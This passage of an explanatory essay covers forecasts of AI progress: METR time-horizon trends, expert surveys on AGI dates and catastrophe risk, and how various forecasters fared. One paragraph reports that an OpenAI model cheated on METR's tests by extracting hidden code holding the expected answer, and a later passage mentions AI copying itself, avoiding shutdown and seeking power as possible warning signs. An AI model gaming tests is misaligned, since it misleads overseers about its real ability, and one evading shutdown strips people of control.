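|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 15 months | 11 months | 4 months |
| 131 days | 22 months | 16 months | 6 months |
| 207 days | 34 months | 26 months | 9 months |

The dates in the table run from June 2026 to December 2028. METR calculated these doubling times before March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered its estimates for recent models, so the true doubling times are probably a little longer.

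METR's later measurements cannot narrow the range much, because the test became too easy for the models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in the set and estimated the rest.

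METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, cheated more often than any other public model tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated its horizon at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the attempts in which it cheated were treated, and considered neither figure reliable. The higher figure would mean that GPT-5.6 Sol had passed the 167-hour mark by June 2026, while the lower would place it slightly below Opus 4.6.

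In November METR replaced the test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models on a broader range of work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, as on METR's earlier chart, it would rise from 12 hours to 167 in about 15 months. But models did much worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, for example, its staff considered none of the results useful.

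### Choices that the data cannot make

Anyone can repeat the calculation for a working month, but each step depended on a decision that METR's data could not settle.

Extending a trend still requires someone to choose what to measure. The 50% success rate is a convention, and few employers would accept a worker who failed at half of all tasks. METR's time horizon for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours at 50% success, but 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80%. That difference is at least 2.4 doublings. At a doubling time of 131 days, a forecaster who requires 80% success should expect the horizon to reach a working month at least ten months later. METR does not report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It does expect a similar trend at higher success rates.

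The choice of tasks also matters. METR's tracker still mentions a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, from the original set of tasks, while Lee gives three hours for the same model because the newer chart uses a changed test. Farmer and Lafond describe a similar problem with television sets, which improved so much that prices from different decades are hard to compare. Electricity prices are easier to compare because a kilowatt-hour is a much steadier unit.

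The starting date has an even larger effect. A doubling time of 89 days multiplies the horizon by about 17 in a year, and one of 207 days multiplies it by 3.4. More data makes the slope more precise, but a longer record helps only if the same process produced all of it, and AI companies train models differently now than they did in 2019. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that the fast pace since 2024 came from companies spending a growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. It predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, because that share cannot keep growing at the same rate once it is large. A forecaster who accepts this argument should use a longer doubling time, but she cannot judge the argument from the chart alone.

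Forecasters also disagree about which curve to extend. METR compared several for the period from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards a fixed date. It rejected the logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. But the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, and METR acknowledges that small differences in early data can imply very different ceilings. A good exponential fit therefore shows that growth has not slowed yet and gives little warning of when it will. Some forecasters instead expect each doubling to come faster than the last, an assumption that moved one date in the AI Futures Project's model by 21 years.

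The shape of a trend can depend on which models a forecaster plots. METR's investigation of Anthropic relied partly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a line that becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. Zvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could see normal progress over the same period, apart from a single jump with Mythos. The case for a lasting acceleration depends much more on models that Anthropic had not released. A forecaster should extend the old slope from a higher starting point if there was a single jump, but use a new slope if the acceleration is lasting. Most outsiders did not have the data to tell which had happened.

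### Does the horizon measure what people care about?

METR's tidy tasks make scores comparable, but they leave out most of what makes office work difficult, such as finding out what a client wants. METR says that models do worse on messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports much lower figures for real work. In October 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That puts their 50% horizon at around two hours, compared with METR's figure of at least 16 hours for a model from March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from her employer, the research organization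 Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that led its capabilities index.

A lower level does not necessarily mean slower growth. In March OpenAI's agents succeeded at 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they succeeded at 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could handle at a 23% success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run pace. Naam found slower growth at 80% success, and he thinks the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. The two calculations cover different months and different success rates, and neither covers enough time to establish a trend.

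If real work lags behind METR's tasks by a constant factor, a forecaster can add a fixed delay. Naam's factor for OpenAI was 33, which is about five doublings, or 15 to 34 months at the doubling times above. If he is right that the gap is growing, a fixed delay will not work, and the forecaster needs a separate trend for real work, which nobody has measured for long.

### What a trend still rules out

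The record of METR's own trend is short, but it suggests that extrapolation is more than intuition, even with so many choices left open. In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought he had good reasons to expect a sudden jump in AI's programming ability, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. A horizon of eight hours by August would have fitted that view. Greenblatt later reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that no such jump had happened. GPT-5 had just come out with a horizon of a little over two hours, and progress was only somewhat faster than the long-run trend. Simply extending the trend would have given a more accurate forecast than following his arguments.

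Ajeya Cotra followed the trend more closely a few months later and was still too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she recalls forecasting the best horizon at the end of 2026 when the record was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 in case progress had sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so half of the doublings she had expected for the year had already happened. Her judgment had moved the forecast in the right direction, but starting from the trend had kept her from a wildly wrong guess.

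Extending a trend also lets us work out what a dissenter has to believe. Someone who thinks that no model will complete a month-long task on METR's scale before 2036 is predicting that the horizon will take about 32 months to double on average, more than four times slower than the slowest of METR's three rates. That could happen if, for instance, companies run short of money or electricity, but the sceptic would need to name a cause and say roughly when it will take effect. Someone who expects the same milestone three months after Opus 4.6 is predicting a doubling time of about 24 days, nearly four times faster than anything METR has measured over a sustained period.

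Naam can instead accept the whole trend and deny that METR's scale measures useful work. Data from inside companies could answer that question between him and the AI Futures Project within a year or two, whereas Hinton and LeCun have no comparable measurement to argue over. Extending a trend still requires judgment in this dispute, but the judgment now lies in choices that other people can see and dispute one at a time. Farmer and Lafond recommend using trends and experts together. The energy evidence suggests that experts are most useful for judging what a technology is like and whether its past is a guide to its future. When experts have forecast a date or a price directly, the simple formula has usually been more accurate.

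## Do AI experts agree, and does argument bring them closer?

One expert's date for AGI may be badly wrong, but the average of many could be better, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. The largest polls of AI researchers come from the research group AI Impacts. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, writes in the group's *FAQ* that she ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The best-known question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

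In 2016 the researchers as a group gave this a 50% chance by 2061. The date was almost the same in 2022, at 2059, but fell to 2047 in 2023 and to 2042 in December 2024. Grace's team published the newest results in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio points out that the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024.

The simplest explanation for the large drop between 2022 and 2023 is that many researchers had not expected such capable AI systems so soon. OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4 between the two surveys. The 2023 survey also drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, but that probably doesn't explain the drop, because researchers from the four new ones held similar opinions to the rest.

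The survey has weaknesses. For the latest round, the team emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the team found its respondents. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

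Some experts had given earlier dates before 2016. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported on a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance that, by 2040–2050, a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The respondents were different people and the milestone was easier, so the comparison doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. But a reader who always adopted the latest expert date would have gone from the 2040s to 2061 and back to 2042 in little more than a decade.

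### Every task, but not every job

Grace's surveys also ask when machines could carry out every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so this date should be no later than the one for tasks, but respondents put it later in 2016 and in every survey since.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
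| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Slow adoption cannot explain the gap, because both questions ask what machines could do, not what employers will have adopted. But the questions differ in other ways. In the 2023 survey, which Grace and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without disruption. Respondents who answered about occupations had first estimated when several particular jobs would be automated, which may have reminded them how much a surgeon, for example, does besides operating. Grace's team says it is not clear why the gap is so large.

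Each respondent answered only one of the two questions, so no one gave contradictory answers. But the team assigned the questions at random, which means the two groups should have held similar opinions, and the difference in their answers must come from how the team asked. A researcher with a settled view of when AI will overtake people would give similar years in response to either question. Many respondents probably had no such view and worked out an answer from whatever the question brought to mind.

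Researchers' forecasts also depend on whether they are asked for a year or a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw responses from 2023. Half of the researchers had named the year by which an event would have a given probability, and the other half had named the probability for a given year. When asked for a year, the median researcher gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 20 years, or by 2043. When asked for a probability, the median researcher gave 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years, or 2063.

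The team got the published date of 2047 by fitting a curve to each person's three answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks with those about occupations, used a median instead of an average, and got 2073, though he has very little confidence that a median is better. A journalist could therefore quote 2047, 2073 or 2116 from the same survey as the year experts expect. Adamczewski found that reports have mostly used 2047, the task figure, which is the earliest.

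### The range behind the median

A single date also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. Adamczewski found that a quarter of researchers gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. On the occupations question, the forecasts for 2080 and 2100 formed two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty, so their average would be a probability that hardly anyone believed.

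The Forecasting Research Institute's panel can show more about disagreement because the institute surveys the same people every month, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. The institute also asks them why they hold their views.

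The panel's date of 2050 for AGI applies only if most panellists agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute first asked how likely that was, and the median expert said 80%. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore nearer 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. On a rough calculation from the published quartiles, it reaches 50% in about 2057.

Those quartiles, 2039 and 2065, show how unsure a typical expert is, but not how much the experts disagree, since they could all give the same forecast and still be very uncertain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites figures on disagreement for another question, from the panel's 2025 forecasts of whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar reward. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher,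 and a quarter put it at 30% or lower.

Some panel results are not probabilities. The institute asked experts what share of panellists would say, in 2030, that events had most closely matched the rapid scenario. The average answer was 23%, which Gizmodo reported as a 23% chance of very rapid progress. But if every expert were certain that 23% of colleagues would choose that scenario, they would all give it no chance of a majority. The institute corrected its report and its post *Introducing LEAP* after criticism from readers, including the blogger titotal.

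The panel's views have shifted a little since it began. In summer 2025 and again the following spring, members rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, so the gap between the groups roughly halved. Neither group had to persuade the other for this to happen, since both had seen nine more months of progress in AI, and the superforecasters, who had expected less, raised their ratings more. But while about 15% of participants raised their rating by more than a point, 11% lowered it by that much.

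### Is the disagreement a matter of ignorance?

Researchers are even further apart on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. In the latest AI Impacts survey, Grace's team asked researchers to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, while the average was 18% because some researchers gave very high figures. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, and he concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

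In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much lower figures for a different event, a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. They put the probability at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Part of the difference comes from the questions, since AI could permanently take power from people without killing a tenth of them, and AI Impacts set no deadline.

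Experts also disagree when they answer the same question, so wording cannot explain all of the disagreement. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk of human extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a Swedish summary, reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and some refused to give a number because too little is known.

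Some researchers may be less worried because they haven't come across the arguments. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that more control helps with almost any goal, which underlies Hinton's worry. The least concerned experts in the survey were also the least familiar with such concepts.

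This doesn't prove that learning the concepts makes people worry, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and those who find the subject silly probably won't learn its vocabulary. Field's sample was also small and self-selected, so his percentages may not hold for AI experts in general. But if ignorance is the main cause of the disagreement, people who spend weeks explaining their reasons to each other should end up closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice.

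### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people. Eighty were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or catastrophic risk in general, and 89 were superforecasters. They estimated the chance of various disasters by 2100 and answered dozens of questions with earlier deadlines.

Participants began by forecasting alone. They then joined teams of only experts or only superforecasters, where they compared reasons and tried to persuade each other. In the third stage, the organisers put experts and superforecasters on the same teams, and in the fourth, each team read another team's summary of its arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

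The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy on long-range questions, so it paid participants for accurately predicting each other's forecasts and for writing arguments that persuaded people. A participant could therefore earn money by understanding the other side even if she thought it was wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the final results. The organisers counted an event as a catastrophe if more than 10% of people died within five years, and as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people were left. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and the chance of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, where the organisers compared about 30 AI experts with 88 superforecasters.

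| Risk from AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. The relative gap was similar for nuclear war. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction at 0.55%, more than seven times as high as the superforecasters' 0.074%. The groups seemed to agree much more about nuclear war partly because all the numbers were smaller. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This suggests that the disagreement isn't only about how AI works, and some people may expect more disasters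 of any kind than others do.

After four months of discussion, few people had changed their minds, even among the most active participants, who could earn money by persuading others.

The format may be partly to blame. In comments on the announcement, participants described teams of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, and comment threads where replies often took more than a week. One said that a single initial forecast about pandemics had taken about 90 minutes, and another had wanted to set up calls to discuss disagreements in depth. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which removed many of the people who might have supplied specialist arguments.

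The experts were not typical of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The effective altruism movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI as a major danger. Many of the experts may have chosen their field because they were already worried, so the tournament cannot show that knowing more about AI makes people more worried.

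Very small probabilities are also hard to state reliably. In a related survey, the institute found that members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", instead of percentages. One of the institute's researchers guessed that tournament participants would be less affected, because superforecasters work with probabilities all the time and most of the experts had thought about these risks before, but nobody had tested the participants. If he was wrong, some of the gap could come from how each group handles small numbers.

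### Twenty-two people, eight weeks

In April and May 2023 the institute ran another study, with fewer people and more discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The organisers recruited 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who were seriously concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

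The participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They disagreed about the likelihood of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years.

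When the project began, the median sceptic put the chance at 0.10% and the median concerned participant at 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The five-point drop is weak evidence that argument worked, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to politicians and the public starting to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

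Each group of participants could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. This is evidence against ignorance as a general explanation for disagreement. But these 22 people had volunteered for weeks of debate and probably knew far more about the arguments than most of the researchers Field surveyed. Someone who has never heard of instrumental convergence might still change her mind after learning about it.

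Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to look for cruxes, mostly questions that events would answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without human help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them. The concerned participants said they would be less worried after years of progress without one. Even so, the organisers calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

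It is hard to find better cruxes because a question can be expected to narrow a wide gap only if the two sides forecast its answer differently. Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic at 1%, which is a gap of 19 points. The concerned forecaster gives some event an 80% chance, and would put the risk at 21% if it happened and 16% if it did not. The sceptic gives the event a 20% chance, and would put the risk at 4% or 0.25%. Both are consistent, since

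0.8 × 21 + 0.2 × 16 = 20, and 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1.

The gap would shrink to 17 points if the event happened and to 15.75 if it did not. But if both forecasters gave the event the same probability, they would have to expect widening after one outcome to offset any narrowing after the other.

In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-range questions. Because they expected much the same events over the next decade, they would learn little about their disagreement from watching those events happen. In the 2023 project, the concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers would find ways to make AI pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics wanted to see whether lethal technologies developed and whether AI systems were caught seeking power. Many popular subjects of debate, such as AI's effect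 on the economy in the next few years, mattered little to either side.

### Agreement about AI, disagreement about the world

The sceptics and the concerned group had similar expectations of AI's abilities. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

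Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted that anyone could wipe out every human quickly. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and thought people would be in a similar position once AI was much more intelligent than them. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. A sceptic would point out that if each of five steps has an 80% chance of being true, the conclusion has only a 33% chance. A concerned participant might answer that several routes lead to the same disaster, and neither could settle the matter by looking up a fact about AI.

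The groups were much closer over a longer period. For the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable within a thousand years, the concerned group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about when the harm would come, although these forecasts are even harder to check than those for 2100.

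Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely take such a change as a sign that something surprising had come to light than simply defer to their friends. By Goldman's test, such deference would add little evidence.

Some sceptics also thought the disagreement mattered less for policy than the gap between the two groups' estimates suggested. One wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies in the same way as to a 25% chance. But the median sceptic's estimate was about an eighth of that 1%. Researchers who take the risk seriously also don't all want the same policy. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% if it developed slower, and 29% if it continued at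 the current pace.

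## Who has forecast recent AI progress best?

The 2022 tournament did little to reduce disagreement between experts and superforecasters, but it recorded what each group expected shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts.

Three of the questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. MATH consists of competition math problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. A fourth question was about reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which AI systems did in July 2025. The table shows how likely each group had considered the actual results.

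| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI did better than either group expected on all four questions, and the superforecasters were further off, even though short-range questions are supposed to be their strength.

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt saw the same pattern earlier, when he collected forecasts of AI performance on benchmarks including MATH between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters on the website Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus were the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, while the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

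### How the two groups still tied

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering within their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and chance could easily explain the gap.

The experts lost some of their advantage on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate on these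 two climate questions.

Many of the other questions could hardly separate the groups because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster who gives such an event a 2% chance gets nearly the same Brier score as one who gives it 5%.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The no-change rule would have been useless for the AI benchmarks, so its success doesn't make it a good way to forecast AI.

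Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift an average forecaster to roughly the 84th percentile. The median probably beat predicting no change, though the evidence is weak, and it did not beat extending the past trend.

Taking the median forecast helps when some people guess too high and others too low. Suppose five people predict benchmark scores of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 90, and the result is 55. Their average error is 17 points, but the median forecast, 50, is only 5 points off. If the result is 95, all five forecasts are too low. Their average error is 41 points, and the median is off by 45. Nearly everyone in the tournament underestimated AI progress in this way, so pooling their forecasts could not have made them accurate.

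### The expert panel in 2025 and 2026

The institute's expert panel started in summer 2025, when its members could already see how far AI progress had exceeded earlier forecasts. Even so, many of the panel's median forecasts were too low.

In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score AI would get on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

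The forecast was too low by three problems, although the result sounds like five years of progress in a few weeks. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The best earlier models had each solved one, GPT-5.2 solved five, and the median expert had in effect expected two in 2026.

The panel also predicted METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from the experts, 3.5 from the superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

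These medians are close to what METR's slowest doubling time implies. From 20 April to the end of the year is 255 days. If the horizon doubles every 207 days, it grows from 1.5 hours to

1.5 × 2^(255/207) ≈ 3.5 hours.

If the horizon doubled every 131 days, METR's figure for models released since 2023, it would reach 5.8 hours. METR calculated both rates for its 50% horizon, but expects a similar trend at 80%. Whatever their reasoning, the panellists' forecasts implied a return to the slower pace of earlier years.

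Benjamin Todd, who is also on the panel, thinks he made this mistake in early 2025. It was unclear then whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between that trend and the earlier, slower one. In October 2026, Todd published a comparison of how his own forecasts and those of superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders had done over 18 months. He ranks the superforecasters and the public as the most pessimistic, and thinks the AI experts did somewhat better but still expected progress to be too slow. He considers the company leaders the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

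The panel's own figures support much of this, but in places they show smaller forecasting errors than Todd describes. Todd writes that most forecasters expected a horizon of three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI had reached it by April. Mythos passed the public's median forecast but was about 20 minutes short of the experts' and superforecasters' medians, with more than seven months left in the year. He also gives 53% as the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025, while the institute reported 33%. The problems on that test change over time, which may explain the difference, and both figures are far above the experts' forecast.

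Superforecasters are not always the most cautious group. Their median forecast for when a model would succeed at 80% of tasks that take people eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

Todd's own forecasts were among the higher ones, but his worst misses were also too low. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it was 94% by September 2026. He thinks he missed partly because he misunderstood how scores rise. On a test where AI has been improving steadily, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects it to gain another two points next will guess much too low.

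Revenue also grew faster than the superforecasters expected. They forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may be too high.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. The researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, though mathematicians have not yet fully validated it. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The question in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) set an easier test than the survey's, since it counted AI that would "solve or substantially assist in solving" such a problem.

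Todd grades himself and chooses which questions to discuss, so his ranking is only a guide. But he doesn't grade himself very generously. Of the five formal forecasts he scores, he says three fell within his stated range and two were much too slow. The panel has also predicted junior hiring, data-centre capacity and the value of AI companies per employee, but most of those forecasts are for future dates.

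### Forecasters who expected AI soon

If most people underestimated AI, those who expected it to transform the world soon might have forecast its progress better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the predictions of 421 such people, who answered a survey by the website AI Digest around the start of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Most had some experience in AI, but usually five years or less.

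| Question about the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: AI research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
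| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than the tournament's, although the respondents had to look only a year ahead. They were too low on cybersecurity and too high on software. The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but partly by luck. While people were still answering, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the FrontierMath record to about 24%. The median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it.

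The survey's respondents did less well on risk. OpenAI rates the risks its models pose, and the survey asked whether each of its four ratings would rise during 2025. OpenAI dropped the rating for persuasion in April, so only three of the questions could be scored. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives these forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% every time.

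Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Their ranges for SWE-bench Verified contained it 87% of the time, so they were slightly too cautious. Their ranges for revenue, the quantity they knew least well, contained it 58% of the time, so they were overconfident.

Within this group, those who expected AGI (machines that outdo people at every task) by 2030 predicted benchmark results slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference was small enough to be chance. One explanation is that people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland disagrees in this way with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades.

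### *AI 2027* against events

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario whose predictions are unusually easy to check. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast events are moving relative to the scenario for each measurable prediction. It estimates that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion by June, but OpenAI didn't reach that value until October. Its revenue forecast for the year was $18 billion, slightly below the roughly $20 billion that OpenAI reached.

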